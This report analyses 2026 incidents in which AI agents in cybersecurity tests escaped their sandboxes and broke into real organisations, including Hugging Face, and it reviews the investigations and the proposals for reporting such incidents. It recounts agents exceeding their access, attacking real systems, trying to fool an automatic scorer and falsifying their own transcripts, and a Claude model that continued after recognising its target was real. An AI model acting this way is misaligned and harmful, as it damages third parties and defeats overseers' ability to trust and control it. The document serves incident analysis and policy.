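OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble three times before the intrusion. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders followed an alert to a test in which agents were exchanging messages through an internal server and using it to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the server crashed, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it.

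The response to the crash would have been respectable for an ordinary software flaw. Staff took the server offline the same day, withdrew the agents' credentials, blocked the route they had used and told JFrog about the flaw. But tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents had not realised that the agents were working together, or that this mattered.

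Dynes and Aguirre argued that organisations relying on plans struggle with tasks those plans don't cover. OpenAI's responders followed their procedure for a broken server, but apparently had none for agents that kept trying to get out. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some of the signals could have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI is now writing rules on what behaviour staff must escalate, who can stop a test and who coordinates notice to affected companies. It expects teams responding to an urgent alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. But an alert had already worked on 27 June, and staff let the test continue, so the 30-minute rule addresses that earlier failure more directly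 than better monitoring does.

### Safety filters that blocked the defenders

Hugging Face used AI to analyze its log of the attack. Its staff first tried leading commercial models, but the requests had to include real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' safety filters blocked these requests because the filters could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one.

The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own machines. Hugging Face estimated that they did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model themselves also kept the log, and the stolen credentials it contained, inside the company.

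METR's investigators met a similar obstacle a few weeks later, even though they were working at OpenAI, with its permission, on its own model. OpenAI had to give them a version without the cybersecurity filters before they could analyse the agents' activity properly.

Hugging Face said that it was not arguing against safety measures. Removing the filters for anyone who claims to be a victim would also help attackers, who can make the same claim. A provider can instead vet defenders and give them wider access, and by 21 July OpenAI had admitted Hugging Face to a programme of this kind. Hugging Face had already done much of its analysis by then, so vetting is most useful before an attack. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines, which is easier for a company whose business is running AI models than for a hospital or a town council.

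### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check whether the same thing had happened in its own tests. According to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began the review on 23 July, two days after the announcement, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations. It told the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July.

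The earliest incident happened in April. In the most serious one, a model obtained credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems during the roughly one hour it was available. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, neither of which had noticed anything, and was still trying to contact the third.

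Hugging Face noticed the attack but couldn't identify the attacker, whereas the victims in Anthropic's incidents might never have known they had been attacked if Anthropic had not looked. Occasional spot checks would probably not have been enough, because the incidents involved only six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six.

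Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. The models therefore mostly mistook real systems for part of the exercise. This explains much of their behaviour, but it fits Claude Opus 4.7, one of the three models, less well. In all four of its runs, it eventually recognised that its target was real and carried on anyway. Anthropic also points out that it found the incidents through a proactive review. The review was proactive in that no victim had complained, but a competitor's announcement prompted it, about three months after the first incident.

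### Who investigated, and on what terms?

OpenAI chose the outsiders who examined its side of the incident, including the security company CrowdStrike. It engaged CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers, validate key findings and suggest improvements. This arrangement can help a company keep an investigator's work confidential if somebody sues, as California did in November. CrowdStrike was therefore closer to an adviser than to an independent reviewer. Hugging Face had separately brought in forensic specialists.

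METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had more independence because they could publish their own conclusions. Under an agreement reached on 29 July, two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

METR and Redwood found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had announced in July that the models were trying to get the solutions to their test. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI's automatic scoring worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, still describes an attempt to steal solutions. Which account is right matters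 for preventing a repeat, because hiding the answers would do little to stop agents that are trying to understand the scorer.

METR had earlier set out what independent researchers would need for a thorough investigation of this kind. The left column follows The Decoder's summary, and the right column shows what the investigators had at OpenAI.

| What a thorough investigation needs | What METR and Redwood had |
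|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the model that did most of the damage, which OpenAI had locked away |
| Complete transcripts, or the test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| A search of the training data for similar behaviour | Nothing, because training was outside the agreed scope |

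OpenAI initially gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators checked this set by trying to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them. From the results, they estimated that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

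The evidence called for some caution. Agents had researched how to falsify their own transcripts, and the investigators found falsified commands in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, all apparently small experiments. Because many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. The investigators caught these agents making mistakes and expect that they missed others.

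OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators, METR and Redwood. OpenAI had added one of the questions. The agreement excluded the events of May, the later break-in at OpenAI, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and how the company handled the incident. METR and Redwood therefore did not examine why staff let the test continue on 27 June. The public has only OpenAI's account of the missed warnings, and those warnings may be the part of the story most useful to other companies.

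OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version.

The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other AI companies from inviting outsiders in, and they acknowledge that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, and there is no sign that OpenAI dictated them. But any investigator who needs a company's invitation will feel some of the same pressure, even if the company behaves well. Anthropic was discussing a review with METR that would include all the transcripts and some access to the models involved. METR would have better access than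 it had at OpenAI, but would still depend on an invitation.

### The October dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact during the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives both sides' explanations for the dismissals.

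OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information and broken clear policies. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to Hugging Face. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes a company statement that called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not published the details.

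The three gave their own account on 8 October in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny leaking to the press and say they do not believe they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. The reasons they describe differ from person to person:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied.
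- Wang said the reason was her access to an executive's email, which she had received for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it had not done so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

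Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the details OpenAI is withholding. The two accounts of Korbak's case are closer than they first appear, because a company can object to how someone shared information without objecting to the investigation. But the letter says OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation during it. If so, Korbak may have had no settled rule to follow. Even by Wang's own account, her case seems to have had nothing to do with METR, so METR alone probably does not explain all three dismissals.

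The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or restricting what outside auditors could see. On 12 September, Sam Altman had publicly promised independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. At the end of October, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that twenty House Democrats had written to Altman asking him to protect whistleblowers at the company.

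Korbak and his colleagues also asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would be useful whichever side is right about the dismissals. METR's investigators could not search OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask its researchers for data and for explanations of how colleagues had compiled it. Employees who are unsure which answers might get them fired are likely to tell the next investigators less.

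## How should responses to AI incidents be coordinated?

Hugging Face and OpenAI worked out what had happened in July only when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials. No outside body had the job of comparing what the two companies knew. Several groups have since offered to do this kind of work, but almost none could force a developer to answer a question, and the American laws that require developers to report incidents probably did not cover this one.

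### Where the comparison with software flaws breaks down

Some of the methods for handling software flaws also work for AI. A trick that gets past one chatbot's safety rules often works on others, so a single report can help several developers. For this reason, Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center that would take reports in a standard form and send them to every affected company, much as CERT/CC does for software. An AI incident can also involve ordinary software flaws. For example, JFrog could patch the server software that OpenAI's agents had taken over.

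The agents' behaviour is harder to repair. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs as saying that when a model uses access it should not have, "there's no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish". An agent may also misbehave in one run and not in the next, so repeating a single test can't show that a developer has solved the problem.

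Anyone defending a system against Log4Shell could study the code and install the fix without asking permission. But when an agent runs on a developer's own servers, only the developer has the full record of what it did and can stop it at the source. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, but OpenAI's tests continued for another six days.

On the other hand, responders to an AI incident have far fewer people to call than responders to earlier software crises did. Apache had no list of Log4j's users, and the Conficker volunteers needed help from more than 100 registries. The victim of an attack by an advanced AI agent could call every leading American AI developer in a morning.

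This advantage disappears when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can then run a copy, and nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. Hugging Face benefited from this access when it used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack. If a criminal used the same model in an attack, contacting its developer would achieve little, and responders would have to block and clean up as they did with Conficker.

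| | Flaw in open-source software | Agent on the developer's servers | Agent on downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can study it? | Anyone | The developer and people it invites | Anyone can study the model, but only the operator has the logs |
| Who can stop it? | Each user, by installing a patch | The developer | Whoever runs that copy, or their hosting company |
| Who else needs to know? | Every user, most of them unknown | The victims and a few other developers | The victims, hosting companies and police |

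*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Its own working definition covers both events that caused harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. Krell expects reports of near misses to be the most valuable, because without them nobody would hear about an agent that tests a boundary and fails to cross it.

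NIST, the US standards agency, began sorting incidents into types at a workshop in May 2026. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposes separating attacks on AI systems, such as stealing a model or poisoning its training data, from harm caused by people using AI or by AI malfunctioning. The incident in which agents broke into OpenAI's own research systems arguably belongs in both categories. If a company sends attacks to its security staff and harm from use or malfunction to its safety staff, the two teams could investigate different parts of the same incident without knowing it.

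### Who could take the call?

The most detailed proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which the Open Secure AI Alliance published as a draft on 4 August. The alliance is a Linux Foundation project with more than 120 member organisations. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), the drafters came from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members. These companies include the victim of the July attack and the security company that had assisted OpenAI's lawyers.

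According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report incidents such as an AI system getting into someone else's computers without authorisation, exposing confidential information, or continuing to probe a real target after its operator suspects that something is wrong. They would also have to report certain near misses. Members would have to report an incident even if the model mistakenly believed it was in a simulation, so the rule would cover the three break-ins Anthropic found in its own tests.

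Members would tell affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days. They would publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, and report on repairs within 90. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour deadline for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data. Members would also have to keep the agents' instructions, actions and credentials as evidence, a record that an Nvidia executive compared to an aircraft's flight recorder.

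SAFE would have no power over companies that stayed out, and in August neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the Open Secure AI Alliance. Government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers". The alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still lists SAFE as a request for comments.

Those two developers already share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose other members are Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. In March 2025 the members agreed to exchange information about flaws in their models, threats to those models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. They may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* credits the first year of sharing with "concrete safety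 and security improvements" but gives no examples. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had earlier found it unclear how members were using the agreement. Hugging Face is not a member, so it could not have raised the alarm through the forum.

The other candidates are public bodies or depend on government support.

| Body | Who runs it | What it handles | What it can compel |
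|---|---|---|---|
| AI-ISAC (planned) | The Department of Homeland Security would lead it | Threats to AI systems in critical infrastructure | Nothing, if it works like other ISACs |
| AI Security Incident Response Team | Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute | Flaws in AI systems and attacks on them | Nothing |
| NIST's incident management work | The Commerce Department | Guidance for responders, not reports | Nothing |
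| AI threat fusion centre (proposed) | Government and AI companies would cooperate | Intelligence about people who might misuse AI | Undecided |
| Super Intelligence Force | The White House | Federal contacts with AI firms, infrastructure operators and civil society | No announced powers |

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called for the AI-ISAC and told NIST to help add AI to the standards and working methods of existing response teams. NIST plans to start by updating its advice on cyberattacks against AI and writing recommendations on misuse and malfunction. Carnegie Mellon's team, formed in 2023, belongs to the same institute as CERT/CC, so it has experienced colleagues, but the old doubts about the institute's closeness to the government also apply to it.

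Rebecca Hersman wants the fusion centre for a different problem. On 12 June the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) describes the government and the company as playing a "pickup game", making up the rules as they went. Hersman worries especially about biology. Companies understand what their models can do, but intelligence agencies' knowledge of would-be attackers is classified, and no established channel connects the two. A fusion centre might help to stop a state from using AI to develop a weapon, but it would have helped Hugging Face less, since no foreign government or criminal was involved.

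President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Geller reported that its task is to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with companies and other groups. Companies could at least learn from this which federal office to call, but coordinating agencies is different from investigating an incident.

### Did anyone have to report the breach?

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". Developers must report within 15 days in California, where the law has applied since January 2026, and within 72 hours in New York, where it will apply from 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first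 state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

All three laws define a critical safety incident in the same words. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis from the Institute for Law and AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) tested the Hugging Face breach against that definition. Three of its four categories require actual harm, with thresholds ranging from bodily injury to either more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The breach injured no one and caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

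The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer, and it has three parts. Arnold and Llerena were unsure about each:

- The model must use deceptive techniques to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents got around restrictions, but in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide it.
- This must happen outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack, but apparently not whether they would attack a real company.
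- The incident must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought this would be the hardest part to satisfy, because the damage was so far from the mass casualties the laws have in mind.

The first part became easier to argue in August, when METR and Redwood Research reported that some agents had experimented with falsifying their own transcripts. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), California officials still thought the breach did not meet the threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should not have vetoed an earlier, broader bill. The state did not need a reporting duty to sue OpenAI, and its attorney general did so in November over the same breach (*California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, LAist, 2026).

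The definition is also circular. A reporting law is supposed to prompt investigations, but a developer may need a long investigation to find out whether a model deceived it or whether the risk of catastrophe has grown, and therefore whether it must report. Arnold and Llerena would instead require a short report whenever an event is unexpected, reveals advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, or exposes a security failure. They would also give officials power to investigate, since the current laws require little more than a date and a brief summary.

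Europe's rules are broader but had little force in July, because the European Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* notes that the EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. A code of practice that OpenAI has signed gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, according to GovAI's September policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. GovAI adds that the European system does not require an outside investigation, or require developers to routinely share what they learn with one another.

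The United States has no equivalent federal law. The White House has a voluntary framework for advanced models, but Axios' sources said it contains no process for publicly reporting incidents that happen before a model's release. The sources were relying partly on memory because officials had not let company representatives scan or photograph the document.

In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The state also has to decide what to do with the reports it receives. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. The state could easily lower the threshold for reporting incidents and then leave the reports unread, just as some national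 CERTs apparently left warnings about vulnerable websites unread.

### An illustration: five days in July under three designs

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and the companies connected their investigations on 20 July. The illustration below is hypothetical except for the dates. It shows how those five days might have gone under three arrangements if each had already existed and both companies had taken part.

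Three things could help coordinate responses to AI incidents. The first is a list of security contacts at every leading developer, which any victim could use at any hour. The second is a confidential clearinghouse with SAFE's deadlines. The third is a public body that can order developers to search their records.

The illustration also depends on a guess about how long a search takes. Anthropic found its three incidents within about a day of starting to look. OpenAI might have been similarly quick. Its test environment was not supposed to reach the internet, so any traffic from there to Hugging Face should have stood out.

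| Day | Contact list | Confidential clearinghouse | Public body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 16 July | Hugging Face asks every developer whether its agents were responsible | Hugging Face is still preparing its report | Officials read the announcement |
| Friday 17 July | OpenAI finds the traffic and tells Hugging Face | The report arrives on the last permitted day, and staff ask members to search | Officials order every developer to search |
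| Saturday 18 July | OpenAI can stop its tests | OpenAI finds the traffic, if someone reads the request at the weekend | Developers' lawyers study the order |
| Sunday 19 July | The two companies investigate together | The clearinghouse puts the companies in touch | OpenAI finds the traffic |
| Monday 20 July | Other developers may still know nothing | Other members receive a warning | Officials tell Hugging Face and can demand records |

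The contact list comes out fastest, and would have given OpenAI a chance to stop its tests before agents read its stored secrets that Sunday. But this ranking depends on the assumptions. The clearinghouse could have been fastest if Hugging Face had reported to it on the 14th.

It matters more that all three arrangements prompt developers to look for harm they do not suspect. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether it was a victim, but nobody asked whether OpenAI had caused the harm. A list of phone numbers would not have helped unless somebody had thought to ask that question.

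The contact list also depends on developers answering honestly. A company that finds incriminating traffic may well consult its lawyers before it tells the victim. Only the public body could require developers to answer, including those that had joined no voluntary scheme.

Private contact can also keep other developers from learning about an incident. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had settled the matter quietly, Anthropic might not have searched its own records. A contact list therefore needs a rule requiring someone to tell the other developers afterwards.

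Even if all the laws had applied, their deadlines would not have sped anything up. The countdown to each deadline starts only when a developer learns of its model's role. OpenAI learned this on 20 July and announced its responsibility the next day. New York's deadline would have fallen on 23 July, the European code's on 25 July and California's on 4 August.

Near-miss reporting could have started the process earlier. On Sunday 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of one of its servers. If SAFE's rules counted this as a near miss, a report would have been due by Thursday 9 July, two days before the attack on Hugging Face. SAFE could not have stopped the tests, which had already resumed. The report would have helped only if an outsider had recognized the importance of what OpenAI's own staff had missed.

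GovAI recommends more reliable ways of tracing agents to their developers. If Hugging Face had known on 13 July whose agents it was dealing with, it could have called OpenAI that day. An escaped agent might remove its label, so identification would probably have to rely on something the agent cannot change, such as the developer's network.

### Should reporting be voluntary?

The Frontier Model Forum makes the fullest case for voluntary sharing. It argues that companies have to trust one another before they will describe their own failures, and that they will say less if doing so exposes them to fines, lawsuits or competitors. It also warns that broad reporting duties could produce so many trivial reports that serious incidents are missed, and that short deadlines make reports unreliable. The Forum accepts mandatory reporting of clearly defined incidents but would leave most near misses to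 voluntary channels. At NIST's workshop in May, it said it had no role in mandatory reporting and cautioned that organizations receiving reports also need to be able to respond to them.

The Forum's members would have to obey any new rules, so they have an interest in keeping those rules narrow. Still, the concern about trust is well founded, since California's complaint cites findings that OpenAI itself published.

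Voluntary disclosure has also produced a lot of information. On 16 September, OpenAI described six more incidents, in which agents had made up data, put files on the public internet without permission and hidden their mistakes (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). By the end of the month, it had notified 100 outside organisations (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). No American law specific to AI incidents seems to have required these disclosures.

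But OpenAI made these disclosures after a public scandal, and it chose what to include. Consumer groups such as Public Citizen argue that voluntary promises from AI companies cannot replace enforceable rules. Arnold and Llerena point out that under a voluntary system, the companies that disclose most attract the most scrutiny, while a company that keeps quiet looks safer than it is. Requiring every company to disclose would remove this unfair disadvantage.

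A public body can also compel a company to hand over information it would rather withhold. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI around the start of October, which neither SAFE nor the Forum could do. However, the subpoena came more than eleven weeks after the breach. Such powers are more useful for investigating an incident than for stopping it.

SAFE's supporters cite NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots and others report their own mistakes confidentially. That comparison supports combining voluntary and compulsory reporting. American pilots have a strong reason to use NASA's system, because the aviation regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional violations if they report within ten days. The system does not cover accidents or crimes, and a separate federal board investigates accidents and can issue subpoenas. SAFE would copy the confidential reporting,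 but not the penalty waiver or the investigator with subpoena power. Axios notes that SAFE offers companies no formal legal protection, though Nvidia's deputy security chief said there had been "very little pushback" from potential members.

GovAI's recommendations are closer to the whole aviation system. They would require companies to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use, and would require independent investigations of serious incidents. In return, governments would test legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which compares nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, considers how mandatory reporting thresholds and voluntary channels can work together.

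The Forum and GovAI disagree most sharply about near misses. OpenAI's three early warnings support GovAI's position, but only if the reporting rule is simple. Staff who did not realise that the agents were cooperating could not have reported "deception" or "increased catastrophic risk", but they did know that an agent had taken administrator control of a server without permission. A duty to report such facts in a few lines would be easy to understand and take little effort to follow.

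Reporting deadlines could depend on who needs the information. Arnold and Llerena think that events like the Hugging Face breach may allow a relaxed timetable, so that the company can concentrate on containing the damage. This makes sense for the full report to a regulator. But a victim needs to know within hours which credentials to cancel, and the company can tell them that before it has worked out why the agents misbehaved.

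### Agreeing on plans before the next incident

Leading developers have published safety policies that specify when they will add safeguards or hold back a model. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that these policies concentrate on preventing harm and contain little about how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would respond together if prevention failed. In a crisis, these groups would be discussing the most important questions for the first time, or acting without knowing how the others were likely to react.

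Mengesha blames incentives more than carelessness. A developer that pays for staff on standby, or commits to stopping a profitable model, bears the whole cost, while the benefits go to everyone. Each company would therefore prefer the others to pay. Vague plans also leave managers free to decide later.

Uncertainty makes coordination harder. Mengesha cites experiments in which players contribute money to avert a shared disaster. When players don't know exactly how much is needed, contributions collapse, even among those who want to cooperate. The games were about climate change rather than AI, but AI developers face a similar uncertainty because they disagree about which abilities are dangerous.

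Mengesha proposes a public Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would write scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff would compare the plans and look for gaps. Organizations with good plans might receive lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and a company that ignored its own plan could forfeit a bond.

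One useful scenario would be a company announcing an attack by AI agents of unknown origin. Each developer would have to write down who would search which records, how soon, and whom they would tell. If OpenAI had committed in such a plan to searching within 24 hours, someone would have been looking for the July traffic by the 17th. Writing the plan costs little compared with the standby staff and bonds that other scenarios might require.

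A plan to pause training would be more difficult. If several developers filed plans to pause whenever a competitor did, they might face another antitrust suit like the one chatbot subscribers brought. A government that wants such plans would first need to settle the antitrust question. The plans could also be wrong, or go out of date as quickly as the defences against each version of Conficker.

Other specialists also consider this kind of preparation cost-effective. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, who ranked incident response playbooks third among AI security measures for cost-effectiveness. They ranked sharing information about incidents second for importance but sixth for cost-effectiveness, perhaps because building a trusted exchange takes longer than writing a playbook. The group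 was small, and some of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and supplied the test environment in Anthropic's incidents.
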